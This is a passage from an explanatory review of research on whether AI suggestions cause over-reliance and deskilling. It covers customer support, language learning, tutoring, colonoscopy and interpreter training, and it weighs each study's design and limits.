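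This is useful evidence against the simplest version of over-reliance, in which good agents stop thinking and accept every suggestion. It does not rule out a subtler version, because the same suggestion can improve a weak agent's reply and worsen a strong agent's. An agent who writes better replies than the assistant could be using too many suggestions even at 18%. The measure of whether the assistant had understood the problem is also imperfect, since it relied on the category the agent recorded at the end of the chat, and the suggestion may have influenced that choice.

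Ni and colleagues' preferred explanation would matter less in most spoken conversations, where a speaker has one partner and no other chats to switch to. If over-reliance caused the decline instead, it could matter just as much in speech.

The Alibaba trial can't show whether anyone learned from the suggestions. The company gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended, and Ni and colleagues leave learning and deskilling to future research.

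### Can a translation tool teach the words it supplies?

People who borrow wording in a second language may remember it for next time or forget it once they send it. In *ChatLearn*, Qin, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026) added lessons to a translation tool to encourage learning. They asked 43 pairs, each with a native English speaker and a native Chinese speaker, to discuss social media by text for about an hour. The Chinese speakers could write partly or wholly in Chinese and have the tool turn it into English, and they could also translate their partner's messages.

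For 21 pairs, that was all the tool did. The other 22 pairs had ChatLearn, which added three features:

- If the user wrote part of a sentence in Chinese, the tool underlined the matching English words in its translation and explained them.
- Users could select an unfamiliar expression in their partner's message to see an explanation and an example.
- When the conversation returned to a similar subject, a card showed the expression again, in the sentence where the user had first met it.

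For example, a user who wrote a mostly English sentence about the food in Chongqing might see "cuisines" underlined, and the word could reappear on a card when the conversation returned to restaurants. Such spaced review, or repetition at intervals, is a well-established way to learn vocabulary.

Nobody told the Chinese speakers to learn anything. At the end, they had three minutes to write down as many newly learned expressions as they could remember. They also rated the conversation on scales from 1 to 7.

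| Average for the Chinese speakers | Translation only | ChatLearn |
|---|---|---|
| New expressions recalled | 2.05 | 3.91 |
| How clearly they felt they had expressed themselves | 6.14 | 5.27 |
| Responsiveness (how timely and smooth their replies felt) | 5.67 | 5.20 |
| Messages sent | 49 | 35 |

ChatLearn users remembered nearly twice as many expressions but sent over a quarter fewer messages, and they felt they were less clear and less responsive. All four differences were statistically significant. The users' partners did not rate the two kinds of conversation significantly differently.

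ChatLearn users may have written just as clearly as people with the plain tool, despite the lower rating for clarity. In interviews, some ChatLearn users described checking translations before sending them, while people with the plain tool tended to accept what it gave them. One user of the plain tool said they looked closely at only one or two translations, found them good, and paid little attention after that. Checking may have made ChatLearn users more aware of what could be wrong with a sentence. If so, their lower confidence could partly be a sign of less over-reliance, but the researchers did not test whether either group let more mistakes through.

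The study compares two aids, so it doesn't show whether either is better or worse for learning than no aid. People who spent an hour struggling to write English alone might have learned fewer words than those who used plain translation, or they might have learned more, because they would have had to search their memories for each word. Participants also took no vocabulary test beforehand and decided for themselves which expressions were new. ChatLearn pointed out new expressions throughout, which may have made them easier to list as well as easier to remember.

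The recall test came straight after the conversation, so it did not measure what people remembered a week later. It also asked them to write words down, which is much easier than producing them mid-sentence. Users of the two tools did not differ significantly in how confident they felt about using the expressions they recalled.

It is also unclear which feature helped. How often people interacted with the review cards did not predict how much they recalled, although they could have read a card without clicking on it. People who reported thinking harder about new expressions recalled more, but they were asked about this after the recall test, so doing well on the test may have led them to believe they had thought harder.

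ChatLearn users remembered many more expressions than people with plain translation, but they did not feel that they had learned significantly more. People's impressions of what they learned from an aid may therefore be a poor substitute for a test.

The method might be harder to use in speech. Several people reviewed their cards while waiting for the other person to type, and one said that in fast-paced chats "there might not be such opportunities." Spoken conversation has no such gaps, because each person has to listen while the other talks. The expressions could instead be collected during the conversation and reviewed afterwards, as some participants said they would prefer.

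### Tutors who supervise an AI

Tutors are a promising group to study because good tutoring depends on asking the right question at the right moment, and tutors can easily reuse a suggested question with the next student. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which 17 experienced tutors helped 13- to 15-year-olds with mathematics by text chat. In some sessions, the tutors wrote every message themselves. In others, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted each message for the tutor to approve, edit or replace.

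The tutors approved 76% of the drafts unchanged or after changing only one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. This is twice the adherence rate of the customer-support agents, but it does not by itself show over-reliance. When the tutors reviewed their edits and rewrites after the trial, they found only five factual errors among the 3,617 messages the model drafted.

They also made many of the judgements themselves. The largest group of edits, 44%, changed the pace of the lesson, often because the model kept generating prompts for a student to explain an answer when the student was losing patience. About a fifth changed the tone.

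Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned from the drafts. One had previously tried to identify a student's misconception herself, and noticed that the drafts included questions about what had led students to their answers. Another compared the experience to watching a colleague teach and thinking, "I hadn't thought of explaining it that way before." These are only impressions, which can differ widely from test results, as they did for ChatLearn's users.

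The trial could have provided a better test, because the same tutors worked with and without the model over seven weeks. If the tutors were learning, their students should have done better in later unaided sessions than in earlier ones, after allowing for the students' own progress. The LearnLM Team raise the possibility that tutors used what they had learned in their unaided sessions, but did not measure this. They note that it could have made the model look less useful than it was, by improving the unaided sessions it was compared with. Students got the first question on the next topic right 66% of the time after a session with the model and 61% after a session with a tutor alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

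Another trial, *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), found that tutors with live suggestions asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often than tutors without them, and were less likely to offer generic encouragement. Asking for an explanation is generally the better teaching method, so the suggestions seem to have improved their teaching. But the tutors had the suggestions available when they asked these questions, so they may have learned to ask for explanations, or they may have been following advice they would not have thought of alone.

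### Smart glasses that named emotions

The agents, language learners and tutors in these studies all typed, so they had more time than a speaker would to compare a suggestion with their own idea. That comparison may be part of how people learn. None of the studies tested how adults perform without suggestions after months of using them in spoken conversation.

An older trial tested the effects of live cues in face-to-face interaction, though with children and for a different purpose. It used Superpower Glass, software for an early pair of smart glasses called Google Glass. According to *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning*, an autistic child wore the glasses while interacting with a parent, and the software recognised the emotion on the parent's face and gave the child a cue about it. The child still had to decide how to respond, so the cues were closer to the emotion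 labels on a call-centre screen than to a suggested sentence.

Catalin Voss and colleagues at Stanford University randomly assigned 71 children aged 6 to 12 to two groups (HealthDay, 2019). All of them received standard behavioural therapy, and 40 also had the glasses, which their families were asked to use at home for 20 minutes four times a week for six weeks. The children with the glasses gained 4.58 points more than the others on the socialisation part of the Vineland scale, which measures everyday social behaviour, according to HCPLive's *Study Explores Efficacy of Wearable Tech for Children with ASD*. The scale has a standard deviation of 15, so the improvement was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, but it was statistically significant. The children with the glasses also improved more on other measures, including one of social responsiveness, but those differences were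 not significant (Psychiatric News, 2019).

This study is closer to the ideal test than any of the studies with adults. The researchers measured the children before and after, and compared them with children who never had the glasses. The scale covers everyday behaviour, and the children were supposed to wear the glasses for only 80 minutes a week, so most of the behaviour it measured would have happened with the glasses off. The gain suggests that some children learned something they could use unaided.

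Vineland scores rely largely on what parents or carers report, and these parents knew whether their child had the glasses. The glasses also gave families a reason to spend extra time practising social interaction together, which might have helped even without the software. A control group whose parents played similar games without the glasses would have separated the effect of the software from the effect of the extra practice.

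An earlier pilot study, *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, had no control group. Twelve of its 14 families said their child made more eye contact by the end. Children kept the glasses for 4 to 19 weeks, and those who had them longer did not improve significantly more. With so few children, the study could easily have missed a benefit from longer use, but the result does not support the idea that the children learned from the glasses themselves.

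Superpower Glass also differs from most live suggestions because its designers wanted children to learn to recognise emotions without it, and families used it in short, dedicated practice sessions. A child given a cue such as "happy" still has to look at the face and work out what to say, so they get much more practice than someone who sees a finished sentence on a lens.

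## Do skills decline in other tasks where people use AI?

Most tests for deskilling have involved arithmetic, programming, essay writing or medicine, not conversation. People who do badly in these studies after using AI may have lost a skill or failed to learn one. Fluent adults who use live suggestions mainly risk losing skill, but people learning a second language or starting a call-centre job also risk never building it.

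How much a study can say about either depends on its design.

| Design | What researchers compare | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | People who had AI by chance and people who did not, all tested alone afterwards | Whether the effect lasts, if the experiment is short |
| Before-and-after study | Unaided performance before and after AI arrived | Whether something else changed at the same time |
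| One-off survey | Heavy and light users at a single moment | Whether AI use or the difference in ability came first |

### When researchers took the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, published in April 2026, reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In two of them, people worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a user could get the right answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. The third experiment used the same design for reading comprehension, with five questions before the AI was removed and three after. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes.

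| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences were statistically significant except skipping in the second experiment.

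The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. This excluded 26% of the people working alone and only 3% of those with AI, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by testing everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap between the groups' solve rates fell from 17 percentage points to 6.

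In each experiment, the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in solving. Some of the harm may therefore have come from people giving up sooner on problems they could have solved. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that quick answers from AI change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so people might persist longer if they stood to lose a customer or a job offer.

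How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without AI. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had access. But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who had access but said they never used it solved 89%, well above the group without access, even though both had practised without AI. They may have been more able or more motivated.

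The experiments are good evidence that getting ready-made answers for a few minutes can reduce performance immediately afterwards. They don't show whether the effect lasts an hour, or whether it grows or fades with daily use.

### Do other experiments find the same?

No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026, but several teams have run similar tests, with mixed results. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. As in the fraction experiments, some people had an AI assistant, here based on GPT-4.1, and everyone then answered questions without it. People who had used the AI did no worse than the others. Those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations,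 compared with a gain of 1.24 standard deviations while they had the AI.

The final questions were about the same business problem, including its root cause, so they tested what people had learned from the task but not whether they could solve a new problem alone. Cruces and colleagues paid people according to their performance, which gave them a reason to keep trying. Among those with AI, heavy users did substantially better on the final questions only if they had also put sustained effort into the task themselves.

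In another experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI improved people's play in a game while it was available but gave no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Among 97 players, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse alone. Yet after the unaided rounds, players who had earlier had AI rated their own success higher than players who had never had it. After weeks of assisted conversation, a speaker might similarly overestimate how well they talk.

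In the game experiment, players who had explained their reasoning to the AI on at least 40% of their turns did do better alone than people who had never had AI. As with asking for hints, players chose whether to do this, so better players may just have been more likely to explain themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. People who requested help with logic puzzles did worse once they lost access to it, but they may have asked because they were already struggling.

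The results look worse when people are still learning the skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had that access scored 17% lower than other students in a later exam without it. In a randomised programming experiment by Shen and Tamkin, access to AI reduced people's mastery of an unfamiliar code library, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

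That paper also cites a study by Strömberg and colleagues that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The study covers a much longer period than the experiments, but the researchers didn't randomly assign students to use AI, so the estimate depends on how well they accounted for other differences between the students.

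These results fit Maier and colleagues' point that even correct help can hinder learning, but they don't show that people lose skills they already have.

### Did experienced doctors get worse?

The best-known evidence that experts may lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

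In late 2021, the centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

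| Examinations | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it.

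However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never had access to AI, and the centres changed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed or tired, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

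The detection rate with AI switched on was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the doctors had only lost skill at working alone, the software should have made up for at least some of the loss, and it may have. But the same pattern would appear if patients had fewer adenomas to find.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises further objections from other researchers. Some other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. For example, in patients with at least one detected adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.9 in both periods. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, was also almost identical.

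In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that behaviour changed but dispute the interpretation. They argue that doctors with reliable AI may practise spotting growths less and focus more on other parts of the examination, such as making sure they see the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as doctors keep the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study did not measure where the doctors' attention went, so it cannot test this idea. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

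### What later colonoscopy studies found

A Norwegian trial has since tested doctors after removing the AI altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

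| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Neither group's unaided performance differed significantly before and after the period with AI. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a change in the odds of finding a polyp from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. This range includes a modest decline, but not one as large as the 31% fall in odds that Budzyń and colleagues estimated for adenomas.

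Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could explain the conflict. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors who expect to have AI again soon may pay less attention when working without it, then recover once it is permanently removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Ordinary practice over many months could have hidden a small loss of skill among the less experienced doctors.

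A Japanese team led by Okumura followed doctors at one centre for three years. The 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that detection without AI did not decline after AI arrived, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study ran much longer than the Polish one, but some of the team had developed the software, and the doctors could have improved over three years anyway. The colonoscopy studies make a large, lasting loss of skill look unlikely, but a smaller or temporary drop remains possible.

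### Brain recordings and surveys

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. The study had three 20-minute sessions over four months, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026). Scalp electrodes measured connectivity, or how closely activity in different parts of the brain was related. Connectivity was lowest in people using the language model. Margondai and colleagues report that after the first session, 83% of this group could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

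Poor recall is plausible if the model supplied much of the text, and a speaker who reads a sentence off a lens could forget it just as quickly. But forgetting a sentence doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to write one. Lower brain connectivity during an easier task doesn't show damage either, just as a lower heart rate on an electric bike doesn't show that the rider has become less fit.

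Testing for a lasting effect requires people to write without the model after using it. Kosmyna and colleagues held a later session in which people switched conditions, but only 18 took part. In a subsequent comment, Kohrs and colleagues also documented problems with the study's analysis and reporting. The study is therefore weak evidence of deskilling, although it is one of the most widely discussed on the subject.

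Gerlich (2025) had a much larger sample of 666 respondents. People who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking and to report more cognitive offloading. Younger people used AI more and scored lower. Gerlich's analysis treats offloading as the link between AI use and weaker critical thinking, but correlations like these do not establish which came first.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that a survey finds heavy AI users scoring 50 on a thinking test and light users scoring 60.

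| Possible history (invented) | Heavy users before AI | Heavy users now | Light users before AI | Light users now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI weakened heavy users' thinking | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Weaker thinkers took up AI more | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

The survey results would look the same in both cases, because a survey that measures people only once can't show a change over time. The second case is plausible, since in Yu and colleagues' study of the speedup illusion, people who disliked thinking expected AI to save them more time. Age or education could also affect both AI use and test scores, and researchers can adjust only for the influences they measure.

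### Evidence that technology may protect thinking

In the largest body of evidence on technology and ageing, older adults who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This result comes from Benge and Scullin (2025), which combined 57 studies with more than 400,000 participants, according to Margondai and colleagues. It counts against the idea that everyday technology causes a general "digital dementia".

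The link between technology use and better cognitive health doesn't show that technology protects the brain. Someone whose memory is starting to fail may stop using a computer, and people with more money or education may have both more devices and better health. Following people over time helps with the first problem only if the study starts before the decline does. Gerlich's survey has the same two problems, so it doesn't show that AI harms the brain.

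These studies are also only loosely comparable to live suggestions. Most of the technology they cover predates language models, and learning to use a computer late in life may itself exercise the mind. A person can avoid dementia and still become worse at arguing a point without help.

Earlier tools that took over a specific task are a closer match. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. One study found that pilots who relied on automation kept most of their manual skills but became worse at working out what had gone wrong and deciding what to do next. If conversation were similar, a person who relied on suggestions might still speak fluently but struggle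 when a discussion changed unexpectedly.

Unlike calculators, language models can compose a whole argument. This is a good reason to doubt that the reassuring results for calculators will apply to language models, but it is not evidence of harm.

### A neglected risk or an unproven one?

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI developers and safety researchers have overlooked deskilling and addiction. They searched company documents from 2022 to 2025 and the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only ten dealt with threats to cognition or mental health, and none dealt with deskilling. They suggest that companies have little commercial reason to study a harm they could reduce by encouraging people to use AI less.

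The count is good evidence that those conferences neglect deskilling. It is weaker evidence about research as a whole, since studies of deskilling often appear in medical, education or psychology journals, and a keyword search can miss papers that use other terms. Neglect also doesn't show how large the risk is. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that most studies they cite are one-off surveys that rely on self-reports. Yet they describe the colonoscopy study as showing that AI substantially reduced doctors' abilities, while Budzyń and colleagues, who ran the study, concluded only that AI might reduce them.

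Others read the same literature more cautiously. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that current studies do not establish a decline that persists after people stop using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether language models will break with the pattern of earlier tools.

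These positions are compatible, because a risk can be both unproven and badly under-studied. The randomised experiments give reason for concern about how people learn and how readily they give up, but they don't show that AI is already eroding the abilities of adults in general.

### What may carry over to conversation

Most people talk to family, friends and colleagues every day without AI. This practice should help protect basic conversation skills, such as taking turns and following a topic, whereas a student who does all their homework with a chatbot gets no such practice. Similarly, the customer-support agents who coped during outages had kept writing many of their own replies.

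Everyday practice may not cover every kind of conversation. A person who chats unaided all week but uses suggestions in every salary negotiation gets no unaided practice at negotiating. Even some unaided practice at the same task may not be enough. If the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate was real, it happened while they were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. But doctors often get no immediate sign that they have missed a growth, whereas a speaker can usually see when a remark has confused or annoyed someone. That feedback might help speakers keep their skills, or notice sooner that they are losing them.

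Conversation is riskier in one respect, because a speaker with someone waiting may have no time to attempt a reply before a suggestion appears. A suggestion that is a finished sentence then works like a ready-made answer. Students can try a problem before asking for help, and the people who asked for hints in the fraction experiment still had to work out the answer.

People might also become less persistent in conversation. Where someone working alone might skip a problem, a speaker might change the subject, agree too quickly or avoid a difficult call. A person who has come to expect instant replies on the lens might do these things more often without it, even if they could still find the words. Nobody has tested this, and a study that scored only the quality of people's replies would miss the conversations they avoided.

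## How much training do people need to speak and read suggestions at once?

People who start using live suggestions have to learn to operate the tool, to divide their attention between the text and the other person, and to judge when to ignore a suggestion. Learning the controls may take only minutes. The other two skills could take much longer, and a person could become good at reading while talking but still accept bad advice. Anyone who also wants to keep conversing well without the tool needs to practice with it switched off.

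Most of the evidence comes from interpreting, where some courses now teach students to work with live text. Student interpreters have already spent months learning to listen and speak at once, so other people might need more practice to reach the same level. But conversation leaves more room to pause or ignore the screen than interpreting does.

### What can people do the first time?

Defrancq and Fantinuoli (2021), in *Automatic speech recognition in the booth*, gave a live transcript with the numbers highlighted to interpreters who had never used the technology. Accuracy improved for almost all types of number, and the overall error rate fell from 32.3% to 9.8%, according to Russello and Carbutto (2023), in *Enhancing numerical accuracy in simultaneous interpreting students*. People can therefore benefit greatly from live text without training, at least when it repeats something they have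 just heard.

They consulted the display for just over half of the numbers, which may have been sensible if they had heard the others clearly. But Defrancq and Fantinuoli also found some evidence of over-reliance on the transcript.

Experienced interpreters gained much less. In *The Artificial Boothmate (ABM)*, Defrancq and Snoeck report a 2020 test with 22 professionals from the European Commission's interpreting service. The software increased the share of numbers they interpreted completely by 3.1% in one language group and 5.8% in the other. Professionals probably made fewer errors without the software, so the small gain doesn't mean they were worse at using it. Defrancq and Snoeck still concluded that interpreters need training, and their project produced three short videos on the technology, how to work with it and how to prepare for it.

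A course on these tools may not be enough if the software performs badly. Russello and Carbutto tested 16 students who had taken such a course. Eight interpreted a nine-minute speech containing 64 numbers with software that displayed the numbers, and the other eight had a fellow student beside them writing the numbers down. The published error counts are inconsistent, so it is unclear which group did better, but both got roughly half the numbers wrong.

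The software displayed only 51 of the 64 numbers correctly. Half of its delays were longer than 2.7 seconds, and the longest was almost 19. Students often left a number out when it appeared late or not at all. Russello and Carbutto interpret this as a sign of over-reliance, which is possible, but the students with a human helper left out slightly more numbers (192, compared with 180). The study had no group working alone, so we can't tell how many of these numbers the students would have caught by ear.

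Training can't do much about delays like these. Russello and Carbutto cite an experiment by Fantinuoli and Montecchio in which interpreters could wait up to two seconds for a number without performing worse, and up to three without serious disruption. Accuracy fell sharply with longer delays. Everyone faced the delays in order from shortest to longest, so practice during the test may have made the longer ones look easier to handle than they were.

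### What did ten weeks of training teach?

Sijia Chen and Jan-Louis Kruger have tested a more demanding method called computer-assisted consecutive interpreting. The interpreter first listens to the speech and repeats it in the same language to speech-recognition software, which is called respeaking. A second program translates the transcript. When the speaker has finished, the interpreter translates the speech aloud with the transcript and the machine translation on the screen.

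In *A computer-assisted consecutive interpreting workflow* (Chen and Kruger, 2024), the training covered three skills:

- **Respeaking**, which requires listening and talking at the same time.
- **Sight translation**, or translating a written text aloud.
- **Post-editing**, or correcting a machine translation.

Three kinds of training correspond fairly well to what a user of live suggestions has to learn. Respeaking trains divided attention, sight translation trains speaking from a text, and post-editing trains people to treat the machine's wording as a draft that may be wrong. However, post-editing only teaches people to check a translation against a source, and a speaker who is given a suggested opinion has no such source.

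The students in the eye-tracking study described below trained for ten weeks and had another half-day session the day before the test, according to a case study by SR Research, which makes the eye tracker. Ten weeks could mean ten hours of practice or a hundred, so this is only a rough guide to how much training they needed.

Six students took part in the first trial in *The effectiveness of computer-assisted interpreting* (Chen and Kruger, 2023). After training, they interpreted both with and without software. With the software, they paused less, had a lower mental load and interpreted more accurately. The second trial, with another group of trained students, confirmed most of these results.

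| Second trial: effect of the software | Chinese into English | English into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Better | Better |
| Accuracy | Better | Better |
| Fluency | Better | No clear improvement |
| Mental load | Lower | No clear reduction |

The software may have helped more with English because ready-made wording saves more effort in a second language, which English was for the students. Students who were better at respeaking also interpreted better in both directions. This could be because poor respeaking gives the software a poor transcript to translate, or because stronger students were better at both tasks.

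Chen and Kruger's students became more fluent, but live text can also reduce fluency. *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting* (Tan, Orăsan and Braun, 2025) cites an experiment by Cheung and Li, which found that captions made student interpreters more accurate but less fluent. Training might explain the difference, but so might the task, since Cheung and Li's students had to interpret while the speaker was still talking, whereas Chen and Kruger's could wait for a complete translation.

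The trials compared trained students with and without the software, but didn't compare trained students with untrained ones. They show that people can use the software well after training, but five weeks or even an afternoon of training might have worked just as well.

### Where did trained students look?

*Visual processing during computer-assisted consecutive interpreting* (Chen and Kruger, 2024) tracked students' eyes during both stages. While respeaking, the students concentrated on listening and talking and hardly looked at the transcript forming on the screen. Those who looked at it more tended to respeak better. They may have caught mistakes by checking the text, or found respeaking easier and so had attention to spare.

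During the second stage, the students looked more at the machine translation than at the transcript, and seemed to put more effort into reading it. Those who spent a larger share of their time on the translation interpreted better into Chinese, but there was no such link when they worked into English. So a teacher couldn't improve everyone's performance just by telling them to look at the translation more, or less.

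These students almost completely ignored the text while they listened and relied on it when they spoke. Interpreters without such training often looked at captions for most of the time the speaker was talking. The tasks differ too much to conclude that training caused the difference, but the trained students' pattern would suit a conversation. A speaker who followed it would listen to the other person's whole turn before reading, which would lengthen the silence before the reply.

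### How do trainees describe dividing their attention?

Wang, Wang and Yuan (2025), in *The function of ASR-generated live transcription in simultaneous interpreting*, interviewed the 13 trainees whose eye movements Yuan and Wang had tracked. The trainees had tried Zoom in a test session, but nobody had taught them how to use live captions.

Seven of the 13 trainees found interpreting harder with captions, yet nine said the captions helped. Both can be true, because captions can supply a missed number and still be tiring to follow. Three trainees found them disruptive, and one chose not to use them. The captions came in the second half of the session, so tiredness from the first half could account for some of the difficulty.

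They had no common method. By their own estimates, some put as much as 85% of their attention into listening, while others put up to 80% into reading. One tried to divide attention equally but drifted towards the captions. Another began by translating the text and ignoring the sound. This is risky because Zoom's captions can lag by 6 to 10 seconds, according to figures Wang and colleagues attribute to the company.

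This variety suggests that people don't automatically find a good way to divide their attention, even after months of training in a closely related skill. But different methods may suit different people. Wang and colleagues recommend that courses teach interpreters to manage live text, but did not test whether this works.

They also estimated how far the mental tasks compete with each other. Their method, developed by the interpreting researcher Kilian Seeber, adds one point for each mental resource that a task uses, such as reading or listening, and then adds a penalty for each pair of resources that conflict:

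interference score = points for resources used + penalties for conflicts between them

Ordinary simultaneous interpreting scores 9, while listening, reading captions and speaking together scores 13.2 (7 + 6.2). The higher score is calculated from a model, not measured from the trainees' effort. The model assigns beginners and experts the same score, so it offers a reason to expect difficulty but cannot show how much of that difficulty practice would remove.

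### Does a dialogue that waits need less training?

Tan and colleagues tested live text in a setting closer to conversation. Four recent graduates of an interpreting course, who had only seen speech-recognition software demonstrated in class, interpreted recorded consultations between a kidney specialist and a patient. They worked without text, with only the numbers and specialised terms, with a full transcript, or with a bullet-point summary written by ChatGPT.

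The full transcript and the summary both appeared to improve the interpreters' work, even though the software got roughly 15 to 20% of the English words wrong. The interpreters preferred the full transcript. These results are tentative because the study included only four interpreters and was mainly a test of the method.

Unlike most speakers, the interpreters controlled when the conversation continued. The recording stopped after each person spoke, the text appeared, and the interpreter pressed a button when ready. They never had to read while someone was talking or worry about a listener's impatience. Beginners may be able to use live text well if they can take their time. If so, much of the training people need is in coping with time pressure.

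### How much practice do other studies provide?

Most studies of live suggestions measure people soon after they first see the tool. The amount of preparation varies widely, even among studies of professional or near-professional users.

| Study | Preparation before the test |
|---|---|
| Customer-support agents in *Generative AI at Work* | A three-hour training session |
| Second-language speakers using AISA | A practice round |
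| Wang and colleagues' trainees | A demonstration and a test session on Zoom |
| Russello and Carbutto's students | An earlier course, then a five-minute warm-up |
| Chen and Kruger's eye-tracked students | Ten weeks, then a half-day session |

Findings of disrupted conversation are hard to interpret when participants are new to the device. In their first half-hour with smart glasses, people are learning the controls, working out where to look and trying to talk, all at once. Some of the awkwardness should fade with practice, which may be one reason students who used the AnchorNote glasses twice reported fewer interruptions the second time.

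Short studies could also make live suggestions look safer than they are. The customer-support agents followed more suggestions as the months passed, and a one-afternoon trial would miss any over-reliance that develops over months.

Practice should reduce some delays more than others. With experience, people might decide more quickly what to do with a suggestion, and regular users may learn to skim. But they still have to wait for the model, and an average adult is unlikely to read ordinary sentences much faster after a few weeks of using smart glasses.

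### Can people learn when to ignore a suggestion?

Using a tool for longer doesn't necessarily teach people to use it critically. In a 2015 pilot study by Prandi, described by Wang and colleagues, 12 interpreting students used software to look up specialised terms while they worked. Experience helped them fit the software into their routine, but some relied on it too much and others found it distracting.

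People could practise rejecting bad suggestions in rehearsed conversations, where a trainer plants errors in some suggestions and points them out afterwards. Without this feedback, a learner might never discover that a fluent sentence contained a false claim.

The trainer would have to track both how often learners accept bad suggestions and how often they reject good ones. A learner who rejects 9 of 10 bad suggestions but also 30 of 40 good ones has become suspicious of the tool without becoming much better at judging it. Rejc's headset study suggests that this is a real danger, since trust did not recover after the early errors. Training would therefore need to include plenty of good suggestions and explain how they differ from the bad ones.

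Subject knowledge may matter as much as practice with the tool. A tenant who knows local rents can reject a false claim about the market rate the first time they use the glasses, while one who doesn't may accept it even after a hundred hours of use.

### Withdrawing the cues in steps

Prompt fading is a long-established method in behavioural teaching for preventing dependence on help. A prompt is any cue that helps a learner give the right response, such as a gesture, a spoken hint or a complete answer to copy. The teacher starts with enough help for the learner to succeed and then reduces it in steps, so that the learner comes to respond to the situation itself. If the learner starts to fail, the teacher goes back a step.

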